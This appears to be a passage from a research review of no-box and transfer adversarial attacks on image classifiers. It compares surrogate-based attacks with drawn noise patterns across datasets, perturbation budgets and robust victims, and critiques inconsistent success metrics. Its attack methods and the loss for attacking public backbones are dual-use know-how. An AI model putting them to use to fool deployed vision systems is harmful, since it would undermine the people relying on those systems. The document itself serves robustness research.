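| Random noise | 27.0% | 27.9% | 6% |
| Gabor noise | 49.1% | 61.8% | 34% |
| Perlin noise | 57.7% | 73.2% | 46% |

The median is the fairest guide for a no-box attacker, who has to pick a pattern blindly because finding the best one requires outputs from the victim or a similar model. The paper also reports error rates of up to 98.3%, but these count a photograph as an error if any of 1,000 patterns made the victim misclassify it, and finding such a pattern would take up to 1,000 queries. Counted this way, even random noise raised VGG-19's error rate to 57.1%.

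Random noise did little damage even though it changed every pixel by the maximum allowed, so the size of the change does not explain why the other patterns succeeded. Co and colleagues attribute the patterns' success to the networks' early layers, whose filters often look like Gabor patches or blobs of colour. The patterns also resembled those that earlier researchers computed by attacking early layers directly. Patterns that worked well on one of the networks they attacked usually worked well on the others, as expected if the networks shared this weakness.

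They found a similar effect on YOLO v3, which locates objects in a scene as well as naming them. Three quarters of the Perlin patterns cut its standard accuracy score by at least half. However, many photographs were misclassified under almost every pattern and many others under almost none, and Perlin and Gabor noise affected largely the same photographs.

The results only partly support the claim that an effective pattern should be dense. Perlin patterns tended to do more damage to ordinary victim models when their bands were thinner, but Gabor patterns did more when their bands were wider.

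### What a trained surrogate has to beat

Li and colleagues compared their auto-encoders with small ordinary classifiers, whose adversarial images made the victim models lose only 7% of their correct answers at a budget of 25.5/255. Random noise at 16/255 made Inception v3 lose nearly as large a share. Beating this baseline shows that the auto-encoders learned to produce something better than noise, but a texture drawn without any training can also do better than noise.

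In *PGA*'s re-test, ETF and the attack of Li and colleagues each succeeded less than 40% of the time on convolutional victims at 16/255. At the same budget, a randomly chosen Perlin pattern made Inception v3 misclassify 46% of the images it had classified correctly. Plausibly, then, much of the damage at large budgets comes from strong texture itself, and the surrogate contributes less than the published success rates suggest. The victims and photographs differ, so the comparison does not prove that the Perlin pattern is stronger.

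To measure the surrogate's contribution, researchers would need to test a learned attack and a drawn pattern on the same photographs and victim models, with the same budget. No published study of ImageNet classifiers seems to do this for a small surrogate. Zhang and colleagues compared HIT with error rates that Li and colleagues had published for a different set of photographs. The re-test in *PGA* compares only attacks that learned from images.

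Zhang and colleagues' tests of HIT share four victim models with the harder test in the supplement to *PGA*, where the attacker has 2,000 images. Both used a perturbation budget of 16/255.

| Victim model | HIT, no training | PGA, 2,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 88.81% | 87.92% |
| Inception v3 | 90.37% | 75.04% |
| MobileNet v2 | 97.81% | 86.49% |
| PNASNet | 82.12% | 69.12% |

The drawn circles do better on all four, by 10 points on average. Increasing PGA's images from 2,000 to 4,000 raised its average over its nine convolutional victims by about 4 points, which would probably not close the gap. The two papers used different photographs and may have used different trained versions of the same networks, so a direct test could still reverse the order. Without that test, it would still be odd to call PGA the strongest no-box attack at this budget.

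PGA's design makes the missing control with untrained patterns more important. Two of the three terms in its loss push the generator to cover the whole picture with a consistent texture, and *PGA* attributes the method's success, in its supplement, to noise that is dense and spans the entire image. Zhang and colleagues get both properties by drawing patterns directly, without training. They consider repetition a strength, whereas *PGA* lists it in the supplement among the failings of rival generators.

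A learned attack may still have an advantage on victims that are not convolutional. Zhang et al. and Co et al. attacked only convolutional classifiers, and Co et al. suspect that convolution itself contributes to the weakness. PGA succeeded 47.50% of the time on vision transformers and MLPs, but there is no comparable figure for either control.

*Toward Sub-1 kB Identity-Preserving Face Compression* contains the only direct comparison so far between a small surrogate and a training-free pattern. Based on a face-recognition experiment, the paper calls the two attacks statistically interchangeable.

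### Smaller perturbation budgets

One possible defense of surrogates is that drawn patterns work only when the attacker can make them strong. A surrogate's gradient gives a direction specific to each photograph, which should matter more when the attacker can change each pixel only slightly.

Drawn patterns become less effective as the budget shrinks. When Zhang and colleagues cut the budget from 25.5/255 to 16/255, HIT's success fell from 93.61% to 70.31% on SENet and from 96.53% to 79.26% on WideResNet-101, another large network. In their tests over a wider range of budgets, success rises steeply up to about 16/255 and then flattens for most victims.

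But attacks with surrogates weaken too, as Li and colleagues' attacks did at a budget of 0.03. Drawn patterns would have to weaken faster to support the reply, and the face-recognition experiment showed hardly any sign of this. The table gives the similarity between a recognition model's codes for the original and altered faces. Lower similarity means a stronger attack.

| Perturbation budget | Prototype auto-encoder | High-frequency pattern |
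|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.401 | 0.408 |
| 0.06 | 0.628 | 0.632 |
| 0.03 | 0.803 | 0.817 |

The auto-encoder's lead was largest at the smallest budget, consistent with the argument, but it was only 0.014, and both attacks had lost most of their effect at that budget. The question remains open on ImageNet because HIT's published small-budget results do not include a small surrogate tested on the same photographs.

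## Experiments that vary what the attacker knows

An attacker can draw a pattern of circles on a photograph without any other images or knowledge of the victim model, but training a surrogate takes images, sometimes labels, and often some unstated knowledge, such as the victim's list of categories. Several teams have reduced or removed one of these inputs and measured how much weaker the attack became. Some also changed other things, so the direction of an effect is often clearer than its size.

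### How many images

Each surrogate can be trained on far fewer images than the whole experiment uses, as in Li and colleagues' work. To alter a single photograph, an attacker would need nineteen others for Li and colleagues' attack, about 1,000 for the usual version of ETF, and 4,000 for PGA.

Li and colleagues retrained their auto-encoders on different numbers of images, including two and ten, and plotted the results without giving exact values. All their training tasks gave reasonably strong attacks with twenty images or fewer. The prototype surrogates kept improving beyond twenty, while the rotation and jigsaw surrogates seemed to do better with fewer. Li and colleagues attribute this to the limit of 15,000 training steps, since a network converges faster on a smaller set. Longer training might therefore reverse the trend.

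With only two images, the attack probably relies on edges and textures rather than on features shared within a category. The prototype task needs an image from each category, so each image is its own prototype and training amounts to plain reconstruction. The attacker can still push the output towards the other image, but the surrogate is trained on only one image per category, so it cannot learn what dogs or cars have in common.

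For faces, the same team trained each surrogate on ten pictures of two people. Prototype surrogates again gave the strongest attack on FaceNet, a face-recognition network. The jigsaw surrogates failed to learn, partly because shuffling the tiles distorts the structure of a face.

Sun and colleagues tested a wider range, from 2 to 10,000 images chosen at random from ImageNet's validation set. Their curve also lacks exact values, but the victims' accuracy fell as the surrogate's training set grew. The attack still worked with two or ten images. With 10,000, it matched a standard transfer attack whose surrogate was trained on 1.2 million.

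With 1,000 images, the attack lowered the victim models' accuracy by about fifty points, which was within about three points of the result for 1.2 million images. Going from 1,000 images to 10,000 lowered accuracy by only about three more points. A drawn pattern would probably have achieved some of that fifty-point drop without any images.

This comparison varies the attack as well as the number of images, so the match at 10,000 does not show that the other 1.19 million images are worthless. Attacks on the small surrogates used ETF, while the attack on the large one was ordinary PGD on its output. Sun and colleagues report no test of ETF on the fully trained surrogate.

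*PGA* gives a cleaner comparison over a narrower range of dataset sizes. The researchers halved the number of images from 4,000 to 2,000 and doubled the number of passes through the data, so the total amount of training stayed the same. PGA's success rate fell from 71.39% to 67.59% on convolutional victims and from 47.50% to 42.51% on vision transformers and MLPs. On the convolutional victims, three rival generators, BIA, GAPF and FACL, lost between 1.4 and 2.1 points, and a fourth, CDA, gained 2.4. Fewer images are unlikely to have helped CDA, so differences of about two points may be due to chance. PGA's loss of 3.8 points is more likely to be real, but it is small given that the number of images was halved.

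### Labels

Sun and colleagues compared their usual surrogate, which was trained with labels, to two surrogates trained without labels. One of these two used contrastive learning, and the other learned to predict how far an image had been rotated.

| Training of the surrogate | Labels | Average accuracy of the victims |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | Yes | 17.37% |
| Contrastive learning | No | 18.08% |
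| Predicting rotation | No | 20.16% |

Removing the labels reduced the attack's performance by 0.7 points with the better self-supervised task, contrastive learning. The contrastive surrogate did slightly better than the labelled one on two of the seven victims, Inception v3 and DenseNet. The rotation surrogate did worse than the labelled one on all seven, so the choice of self-supervised task mattered more than the labels did. The labelled surrogate could barely classify new images, which suggests that it had learned little from its labels that an attacker could use. Among auto-encoders, too, the advantage of labels shrank to two points after Malik and colleagues improved the label-free method.

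Knowledge of the victim's categories matters more to an attacker who wants one particular wrong answer. In *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer ...*, Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues designed targeted attacks for cases where the surrogate and victim may share neither categories nor training data. Their method first matches the surrogate's categories to the victim's, then pushes the image towards a surrogate category closely related to the desired answer. An untargeted attacker can skip the matching because any wrong label will do.

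### Where the images come from

To test whether the surrogate's training images must resemble the victim's, Sun and colleagues replaced their small surrogate with a ResNet-50 already trained on STL-10, a dataset with ten labelled categories. They did no further training and used only two images from the victims' domain. With ETF, this surrogate lowered the victims' average accuracy to 15.96%, slightly below the 17.37% for the surrogate trained on 1,000 ImageNet images.

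This result is weaker evidence than it looks. The ResNet-50 is much larger than the cut-down ResNet-18 it replaced, and it probably learned from more images. STL-10's pictures also come from ImageNet, so they are closer to the victims' training data than the paper's term "out-of-distribution" suggests. The average also hides that the ResNet-50 did better on four victims and worse on three. VGG-19's accuracy fell from 14.11% to 6.13%, while that of a wide ResNet rose from 20.73% to 24.33%. The experiment does show that an attacker can use a convenient pre-trained model instead of training one, but such a model is not a tiny surrogate.

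*PGA* better isolates the effect of the image source. It trained every surrogate and generator from scratch on 4,000 unlabelled images and changed only where the images came from. The table gives success rates on the nine convolutional victims, all trained on ImageNet.

| Attack | ImageNet photographs | Paintings | Photographs of flowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDA | 44.20% | 47.09% | 45.85% |
| BIA | 54.18% | 54.02% | 54.08% |
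| FACL | 54.38% | 54.39% | 54.21% |
| GAPF | 56.41% | 56.36% | 46.06% |
| PGA | 71.39% | 62.42% | 64.38% |

PGA was still the strongest attack with either replacement, but it lost nine points with paintings and seven with flowers, while BIA and FACL lost nothing. PGA's lead over BIA shrank from 17 points to 8 with paintings and 10 with flowers, so around half of the gain from its added components depended on having suitable images. A likely reason is that the plain SimSiam surrogates used with BIA and FACL learned mainly the edges and textures found in any picture, while PGA's surrogate also has useful deeper layers, which may need pictures of varied objects. GAPF's ten-point drop with flowers is an exception, which *PGA* attributes to over-fitting.

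The results on vision transformers and MLPs were similar. PGA succeeded 47.50% of the time after training on ImageNet photographs, 43.72% after flowers and 41.71% after paintings. Training on 4,000 pictures of flowers worked slightly better than training on 2,000 ImageNet photographs, which gave 42.51%.

An attacker can also compensate for unsuitable images by using more of them, as Malik and colleagues did with paintings, comics and everyday photographs.

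### Training data and categories shared with the victim

In standard transfer attacks, the surrogate and victim often share training data and a list of categories, which gives the attacker unstated knowledge about the victim. *Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy to Improve Standard and Strict Blackbox Attack Transferability* (2020) warned that this overlap could make results too optimistic.

That paper tested surrogates and victims trained on different parts of ImageNet. In one test, the two learned the same broad categories from different subcategories, as if one network had learned "dog" from terriers and the other from poodles. In another, the surrogate and victim had tasks of very different complexity. Attacks on the surrogate's internal features still transferred well, and much better than a standard attack on its output.

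The no-box experiments on ImageNet make a milder assumption of the same kind. Li et al. and Sun et al. took their images from the validation set, which ImageNet's creators collected in the same way as the victim models' training data. Images that an attacker found on the web would probably differ more from that data.

Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting*, tried to measure how much attack results are inflated when the surrogate and victim share training data and categories. Nearly all of the eighteen published attacks they listed used overlapping training data and labels. They downloaded about two million pictures from online services such as Flickr and trained surrogates on a hand-checked selection covering up to 25 categories, with about 1,000 training pictures in each. Ten of the categories are not among the ImageNet victims'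 labels.

Their attack is universal, so the added pattern does not depend on the photograph. A generator is trained to turn random noise into a pattern that fools several surrogates at once. The victims were three ready-made ImageNet classifiers, ResNet-50, VGG-13 and MobileNet-V2. The table gives the average drop in their accuracy. The last column comes from a separate test in which the surrogates were also ready-made ImageNet classifiers.

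| Surrogates | 2 categories | 14 categories | About 25 categories | Victims' data and all 1,000 categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-V3, DenseNet-121, ResNet-18 | 33.63% | 40.33% | 53.89% | 57.80% |
| MobileNet-V3, DenseNet-121, VGG-11, VGG-16 | – | 54.71% | 57.13% | 67.50% |
| MobileNet-V3, DenseNet-121, ResNet-18, ResNet-34 | – | 61.02% | 58.11% | 71.93% |

With every set of surrogates, the attack was stronger, by 4, 10 and 14 points, when the surrogates shared the victims' data and categories than when they were trained on about 25 categories. A conventional test would therefore have overstated this attacker's strength by 7% to 24%. But the ready-made surrogates were also trained on about fifty times as many images, so the difference may be due as much to the amount of training data as to its overlap with the victims' data.

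The attacker's own choices affected the results at least as much as the attacker's knowledge did, so a well-designed attack can outperform a poorly designed one that uses more knowledge. With 14 categories, adding ResNet-34 to the first set of surrogates raised the drop from 40.33% to 61.02%. With two categories and a single surrogate, using a smaller generator and fresh noise for each pattern raised the drop from 10.66% to 20.51%.

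Jalwana and colleagues also conclude that surrogates with more categories generally make better attacks. This holds for the first two sets, but in the third the drop was three points smaller with about 25 categories than with 14. The number of training images also grew with the number of categories, so the experiment does not show which of the two helped.

They then reversed the roles, using ImageNet classifiers to attack victims trained on the downloaded pictures. Accuracy dropped by an average of 31.05% for victims with two categories, 37.97% for 14 and 49.91% for about 25. They take this as evidence that two-category classifiers are inherently more robust, but the same order could arise because classifiers with fewer categories are right more often when they guess at random. A two-category classifier that guesses is still right half the time. The two-category surrogates were right about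 92% of the time before any attack, so reducing similar victims to guessing would lower their accuracy by only about 42 points. With 25 categories, the drop would be nearly 80 points.

The same study gives a rough estimate of how much queries would help. The attacker submitted images that lay between two categories and trained the surrogate on the victim's answers, which show where the victim's boundaries lie. Simple blends of two photographs, 100,000 for each category, improved the attack by about 3.5%. A better blending method improved it by 5.1% with a tenth as many images. These gains are modest for so many queries, but the tests used only surrogates with two categories.

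### The victim's architecture and pre-training

Knowing the victim's network type seems to help an attacker who uses ETF very little. Sun and colleagues reduced VGG-19's accuracy to 18.20% with a small VGG surrogate, but to 14.11% with their usual ResNet surrogate. A matching surrogate also hardly helped against SENet. Early layers probably differ less between network types than deeper layers do, which would explain these results.

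The victim's starting point can matter much more. Many owners build a classifier by adapting a public backbone, a network someone else has already trained on a large dataset. An attacker who knows the backbone may hold most of the victim's parameters. This is more knowledge than a no-box attack allows, but it is realistic because anyone can download the same backbone.

Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*, studied victims of this kind. They adapted 21 backbones, all trained by self-supervised learning, to four datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, and collections of pet and flower photographs. They added either one or three new layers to the end of each backbone, then trained either the whole network or only the new layers. They attacked each of the 352 resulting models using the other models built on the same backbone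 as surrogates, which made about 20,000 comparisons.

The experiments used surrogates that matched their victims in some respects but not others. The attack weakened most when the attacker did not know whether the owner had trained the whole network or only the last layers. Not knowing the owner's dataset had the next largest effect, and not knowing the number of added layers had the smallest. The paper shows these effects mainly in graphs, without exact values.

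The strength of the attacks depended more on how the owner had trained the victim than on how closely the surrogate matched it. When the owner had trained only the last layers, attacks through surrogates were nearly as strong as a white-box attack, which is unsurprising because the rest of the victim was identical to the public backbone. When the owner had trained the whole network, the attacks were much weaker, and giving the attacker more knowledge hardly helped.

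A statistical analysis of the victims' uncertainty about adversarial images supports this reading. It uses the F-statistic, which is large when differences between groups are much larger than differences within them. The statistic was 1,238.7 for the part of the victim that the owner had trained and 1,184.1 for the victim's dataset, compared with 0.5 and 5.0 for the same two properties of the surrogate.

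Arakelyan and colleagues also attacked the backbone directly, without training a surrogate. If f(x) is the backbone's code for an image, PGD looks for an altered image x′ that maximises

1 − cos(f(x), f(x′)),

where cos is the cosine similarity. This attack beat almost all the surrogates and came close to white-box strength. It also beat an attack that queries the victim, but they allowed the query attack only ten queries per image. By the paper's own account, such attacks usually need between 1,000 and 100,000.

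They conclude that knowing the backbone's weights is at least as useful to an attacker as knowing everything else about the victim's training. In the test behind this claim, the attacker who knew "everything else" used surrogates that differed from the victims only in batch size, the number of images processed at each training step. But the surrogates and victims started from the same backbone, so this attacker had its weights too. The test therefore shows that further details add little once the attacker has the backbone, but not how useful those details would be without it.

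The average success rates, which range from 24.91% to 98.96%, are also difficult to compare across backbones because they include images that the victim model misclassified before the attack.

### The effect of removing each item of knowledge

The table lists these effects. They come from different attacks, victims and perturbation budgets, so adding the losses together would not reliably give the total loss for an attacker who lacks several items.

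| Knowledge | Effect of removing or reducing it | How well established |
|---|---|---|
| Thousands of images | About 3 points lost from 10,000 to 1,000 images with ETF, and 4 from 4,000 to 2,000 with PGA; some attacks still work with 2 | Well for the direction; the results for the smallest sets appear only as curves |
| Labels | 0.7 to 2.8 points lost with ETF; 2 with the best auto-encoders | Well for untargeted attacks, with two kinds of surrogate |
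| Images like the victim's | 7 to 9 points lost with PGA; none with BIA or FACL | Fairly well for 4,000 images; the STL-10 test changed too much at once |
| The victim's training data and categories | 4 to 14 points lost | Same direction with three sets of surrogates, but the amount of data changed too |
| The victim's type of network | Little or no loss with ETF | Weakly, from a few victims |
| The victim's backbone | Probably a large loss if the owner trained only the last layers | Not measured against a no-box attack |
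| How the owner adapted the backbone | Largest loss for which layers the owner trained, then for the dataset; little for the number of added layers | Many models, but few exact values |
| The victim's answers to queries | A gain of up to 5.1% lost | Weakly, from surrogates with two categories |

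## Direct comparisons with standard transfer attacks

A no-box attacker often loses only a few points when one item of knowledge is removed at a time. Two teams compared an attacker who has only a few images with one who has a surrogate trained on all of ImageNet. Li and colleagues reported that their tiny auto-encoders were sometimes "on par" with the fully trained surrogate, and Sun and colleagues reported that their attack was only about 3% behind such a surrogate. Both results depend on a large perturbation budget and on fairly weak attacks on the fully trained surrogate.

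### Twenty images against all of ImageNet

The fully trained surrogate in the 2020 comparison was an off-the-shelf ResNet-50, which Li and colleagues called "Beyonder". It was trained on the same 1.2 million images as the eight victim models. The table gives each victim's accuracy under 300 steps of I-FGSM on Beyonder and under the main attack on the prototype auto-encoders with twenty decoders.

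| Victim | Auto-encoders, ε = 0.1 | ResNet-50, ε = 0.1 | Auto-encoders, ε = 0.08 | ResNet-50, ε = 0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 18.74% | 24.96% | 30.08% | 27.70% |
| Inception v3 | 33.68% | 51.12% | 45.74% | 53.58% |
| ResNet-152 | 34.72% | 30.30% | 47.28% | 33.74% |
| DenseNet | 26.06% | 27.12% | 37.66% | 30.58% |
| SENet | 42.36% | 43.78% | 54.42% | 46.70% |
| Wide ResNet | 33.14% | 33.94% | 44.82% | 37.26% |
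| PNASNet | 45.02% | 51.80% | 57.58% | 54.92% |
| MobileNet v2 | 16.34% | 27.02% | 27.32% | 29.42% |
| Average | 31.26% | 36.26% | 43.11% | 39.24% |

At a budget of 0.1, the auto-encoders did better on seven of the eight victims and by 5 points on average. Three of those wins were by less than 1.5 points. At 0.08, the auto-encoders did better on only two victims, Inception v3 and MobileNet v2, and were 4 points worse on average.

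Cutting the perturbation budget by a fifth raised the victims' accuracy by 12 points on examples crafted with the auto-encoders and by 3 points on those crafted with the ResNet-50. The share of the victims' correct answers lost to the attack fell from 64% to 51% with the auto-encoders and from 59% to 55% with the ResNet-50. By linear interpolation, the two attacks would be equally strong at a budget of about 0.089, or 22.6/255. Most recent tests use 16/255, where the auto-encoders would probably have trailed the ResNet-50 by more than they did at the smaller budget in this experiment.

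The win at 0.1 is therefore evidence about strong perturbations more than about surrogate quality. A likely reason is that a perturbation based on a good surrogate's gradient alters details that the victim also relies on, so even a modest one causes much of the loss in accuracy. The auto-encoders' perturbations may act more like a texture laid over the photograph, doing more harm as their strength increases.

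The choice of attack also favoured the auto-encoders. Li and colleagues followed I-FGSM with 100 steps of ILA on the auto-encoders but used I-FGSM alone on the ResNet-50, although ILA would probably have helped the ResNet-50 too. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from the designers of AGS, compared more than a hundred transfer attacks. With a ResNet-50 surrogate and a budget of 16/255, I-FGSM fooled VGG-16 36.5% of the time and MobileNet v2 33.6%. ILA fooled them 68.7% and 64.6% of the time, although momentum may account for part of that gain.

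Similarity between surrogate and victim also affected the outcome. At 0.1, the ResNet-50 won only against another ResNet, and it trailed by the most on Inception v3, whose design is very different. Sun and colleagues saw the same pattern with a fully trained ResNet-18. PGD attacks made with it left Inception v3 with 28.15% accuracy and no other victim with more than 17%. ETF reduced Inception v3's accuracy to 20.22%. Some of the small surrogates' success may therefore reflect how poorly attacks from a single ResNet transfer to unfamiliar designs. An attacker with all of ImageNet could address this by using several kinds of surrogate.

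The auto-encoders trained on ten faces also beat a fully trained surrogate when the victim was FaceNet, but Li and colleagues did not claim this for CosFace, their other face-recognition victim.

### The three-point gap

The "3%" that Sun and colleagues report is the difference between the victim models' accuracy under ETF (17.37%) and under PGD with a ResNet-18 surrogate trained on all of ImageNet (14.25%). PGD was the weakest of the four attacks they ran on that surrogate. Adding momentum lowered the victims' accuracy to 13.70%, smoothing the gradient to 12.01%, and randomly resizing the image to 9.74%. None of these changes improved ETF. With the best attack for each surrogate, the gap is therefore 7.6 points, and the victims are right almost twice as often under ETF.

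The gap was much wider in the paper's other tests. A dash marks a test in which Sun and colleagues report only PGD.

| Test | Small surrogate, best attack | Full surrogate, PGD | Full surrogate, best attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ε = 0.1 | 17.37% | 14.25% | 9.74% |
| ImageNet, ε = 0.05 | 42.61% | 23.69% | – |
| ImageNet, limit on overall size | 24.99% | 10.78% | 2.78% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 0.1 | 21.32% | 3.11% | 2.79% |

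At a budget of 0.05, attacks from the small surrogate removed 36% of the victim models' correct answers, and attacks from the fully trained one removed 65%. As in the 2020 experiment, a smaller budget weakened the small surrogate's attacks more.

In a further test with 5,000 images, the best version of ETF reduced the victims' accuracy to 14.93%, within one percentage point of the result for PGD on the full surrogate. But all the full-surrogate figures in that test exactly match those from the earlier test with 1,000 images. Sun and colleagues probably copied them, so the two attacks may have been tested on different images.

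### Why figures from different papers cannot be ranked

Sun and colleagues also compared their attack with the auto-encoder attack without running the latter on their own victim models. Six of the seven accuracies they list for the auto-encoder attack are identical to those Li and colleagues reported, and the seventh differs by 0.02 points. Yet Li and colleagues' seven victims classified 87% of unaltered images correctly, while Sun and colleagues' victims classified only 67% correctly.

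The table corrects for this by giving the share of correct answers lost at a budget of 0.1.

| Victim | Auto-encoders, 2020 | ETF, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 78% | 79% |
| Inception v3 | 61% | 69% |
| ResNet-152 | 61% | 67% |
| DenseNet | 70% | 66% |
| SENet | 53% | 86% |
| Wide ResNet | 63% | 72% |
| MobileNet v2 | 81% | 84% |

ETF's average lead of about 8 points falls to about 4 without SENet, the victim model whose clean accuracy differed most between the studies.

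Even these corrected shares are not a reliable way to rank the two no-box attacks. Both teams ran an ordinary iterative attack on a ResNet trained on all of ImageNet, with the same budget and the same seven types of victim model. This baseline attack removed 61% of correct answers in the 2020 study and 79% in the 2022 study. The studies used different surrogates, photographs and versions of the victim models, and together these differences moved the baseline by 18 points, more than twice the gap between the two no-box attacks.

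Zhang and colleagues made a different error when they compared the same auto-encoders with HIT, their attack that uses drawn circles. They converted the published accuracies to success rates by subtracting them from 100, so 31.26% accuracy became 68.74% success. This credits the auto-encoders with the 12.45% of images that the victims had misclassified before the attack. They tested HIT only on photographs that every victim classified correctly.

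The mistake happens to favour the auto-encoders. They removed 64% of correct answers, so HIT's lead over them at 25.5/255 is about 34 points instead of the 29 that Zhang and colleagues report. Weak attacks benefit most from this way of counting; for example, the small ordinary classifiers of 2020 get a success rate of 18.71%, although they removed only 7% of correct answers.

Results from recent papers are no easier to combine. *Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features* (Wu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) introduced dSVA, a generator trained on all of ImageNet. With a perturbation budget of 10/255, it fooled the vision transformers Visformer and PiT-B 81.37% and 50.48% of the time. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, the same method had a budget of 16/255 but fooled Visformer and a PiT only 66.1% and 36.5% of the time. The larger budget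 should have helped, so differences in the models, photographs or code must have mattered more.

Papers also still differ in which images they count. *Season*, a 2026 paper on transfer attacks, keeps only photographs that the surrogate classifies correctly, though the victims may misclassify some of them. Wang and colleagues count every wrong answer, including those the victim gave before the attack. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) defines success as any change in the victim's answer, so correcting a wrong answer also counts.

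Suppose a victim model classifies 80 of 100 photographs correctly. An attack makes it misclassify 50 of those, accidentally corrects 5 of the other 20 and leaves the remaining 15 wrong answers unchanged, so the model now gets 35 right. The attack's success rate is 65% if it counts all wrong answers and 55% if it counts changed answers. The number of correct answers falls by 56%, although the attack made 62.5% of the originally correct answers wrong. The accidental correction rate that Jeong and colleagues proposed in 2026 would count the five corrections separately.

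### Standard transfer attacks in 2025 and 2026

Because results vary so much between papers, the fairest way to measure progress since 2020 is within a single benchmark. Wang and colleagues ran most of their attacks on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, with 1,000 photographs, a perturbation budget of 16/255 and ten steps. The table gives average success rates for some of these attacks. The convolutional victim models are VGG-16, MobileNet v2 and Inception v3, and the transformers are ViT, PiT, Visformer and Swin.

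| Attack | Main idea | Three convolutional victims | Four transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | Repeated small steps | 29.3% | 12.3% |
| FGSM | One large step | 45.2% | 16.0% |
| MI-FGSM | Adds momentum | 49.6% | 22.8% |
| DIM | Also resizes the image at random | 64.8% | 40.5% |
| MEF | Looks for images that still fool the surrogate after small changes | 93.6% | 81.6% |
| OPS | Combines random transformations with random perturbations | 98.7% | 94.8% |

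I-FGSM, the attack that Li and colleagues used on their fully trained surrogate, transferred worst of all the gradient-based attacks in the benchmark, behind even single-step FGSM. The best attack, OPS, beat I-FGSM by 69 percentage points on the convolutional victims and by 82 on the transformers. The success rates include photographs that the victims misclassify even without an attack, so they overstate the effect of the weakest attacks.

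The 2020 version of I-FGSM was stronger than the table suggests. With 300 steps and a budget of 0.08, it made MobileNet v2 misclassify 65% of the images it had classified correctly, about twice the benchmark's success rate on that network. The extra steps and different versions of the networks are more likely causes than the somewhat larger budget, since the 2020 attack's success depended little on the budget. Even so, the 2020 baseline was far weaker than the attacks now possible with a fully trained surrogate.

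Vision transformers used to partly resist attacks computed on convolutional networks. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) reports that attacks computed on Inception v3 were much less successful against the transformer ViT-B/16 than attacks computed on ViT-B/16 were against Inception v3. In *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention* (2025), a basic I-FGSM attack on several surrogates at once fooled nine transformers only 20.3% of the time on average. OPS overcomes most of this resistance with a single ResNet-50 as the surrogate. An attacker with all of ImageNet can also use a transformer as the surrogate. The best such attack in the benchmark fooled the four convolutional victims 77% to 91% of the time and the three other transformers 81% to 93% of the time.

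No-box attacks have improved since 2020 too, but not as much. In the 2026 re-test, PGA's success rates were 71.39% on convolutional victims and 47.50% on transformers and MLPs. These rates are well above those of I-FGSM in the benchmark and well below those of OPS, but the comparison is rough because the victims differ.

One entry in the benchmark allows a closer comparison. Wang and colleagues tested AGS, which uses images from outside the victim's domain, on the same victims as OPS, using the surrogate that AGS's designers had trained. AGS succeeded 84.8% of the time on the three convolutional victims, 14 percentage points behind OPS, but only 33.5% of the time on the four transformers, 61 points behind. The lack of a fully trained surrogate therefore seems to matter much more when the victim is a transformer.

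HIT, which uses drawn circles, roughly matched the best standard attack that Zhang and colleagues tried. On the same photographs, with a budget of 16/255, HIT's success rate averaged 88.67% on ten convolutional victims. The standard attack averaged 88.84% on nine of them with the tenth, ResNet-152, as its surrogate, but only 65.33% with Inception v3 as the surrogate. An attacker who chose the wrong surrogate would therefore have done better with HIT. The newest standard attacks would probably beat both.

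Fully trained surrogates have a clearer advantage at smaller budgets. At 10/255, dSVA fooled six convolutional victims 92% of the time on average, and five transformers 64% of the time. At only 4/255, Djilani and colleagues used LGV to fool an ordinary ResNet-50 in 90.11% of cases. LGV trains the surrogate further to obtain many slightly different versions, then attacks them in turn. By contrast, the 2020 auto-encoders removed only 11% of correct answers at 0.03, or about 8/255.

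Results for the generator BIA give a rough idea of how much of this advantage comes from data. Wu and colleagues tested it with all of ImageNet and a fully trained ResNet-152 surrogate, and it fooled their six convolutional victims 80% of the time at 10/255. With 4,000 images and a surrogate trained on them, its success rate in the 2026 re-test was 54%, at a larger budget of 16/255. The victims differed, but the larger budget should have helped the version with less data.

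### Victims trained to resist adversarial images

Small surrogates compare much better when the victim was adversarially trained. Sun and colleagues used a budget of 0.1 to attack ResNet-50 victims trained on adversarial images with budgets of 4/255 and 8/255. They also attacked four of the most robust CIFAR-10 classifiers from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of such models. The table gives the victims' accuracy. The white-box attack is AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks for testing robustness.

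| Victim | No attack | ETF | Auto-encoders, 2020 | PGD on the full surrogate | White-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained at 4/255 | 55.62% | 29.13% | 39.62% | 48.11% | 0.00% |
| ResNet-50, trained at 8/255 | 41.68% | 26.14% | 35.87% | 38.24% | 0.48% |
| Four CIFAR-10 classifiers | 88.75% | 71.20% | – | 83.55% | 0.00% |

On the first victim, ETF removed 48% of correct answers and the fully trained surrogate removed 14%. On the second, they removed 37% and 8%. The auto-encoders also beat the fully trained surrogate on both victims. On a ResNet-50 without adversarial training, the fully trained surrogate produced the stronger attack, reducing accuracy to 8.20%, compared with 24.53% for the auto-encoders.

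Sun and colleagues left the explanation to future work. Adversarial training probably makes a victim insensitive to the fine, model-specific changes derived from an ordinary surrogate's gradient. Attacks on a small surrogate depend more on coarse changes to texture, which may still affect the victim. The choice of layer may also matter, since the comparison is between an attack on early layers and one on a network's output.

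This comparison is weak evidence of how well small surrogates would do against perturbations within the range that the victims' training covered. The budget of 0.1, or 25.5/255, is more than six times the perturbation that the first ResNet-50 was trained to resist and more than three times that of the second. At this budget, the white-box attack left almost no correct answers, so the victims had essentially no worst-case robustness.

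Li and colleagues had noticed the same weakness earlier. Their auto-encoder attack left an adversarially trained ResNet with 39.24% accuracy, compared with 54.12% when they used small ordinary classifiers as surrogates. They did not report the ResNet's clean accuracy or its accuracy under the attack that used their fully trained surrogate, so the result shows only that the auto-encoders beat a weak baseline.

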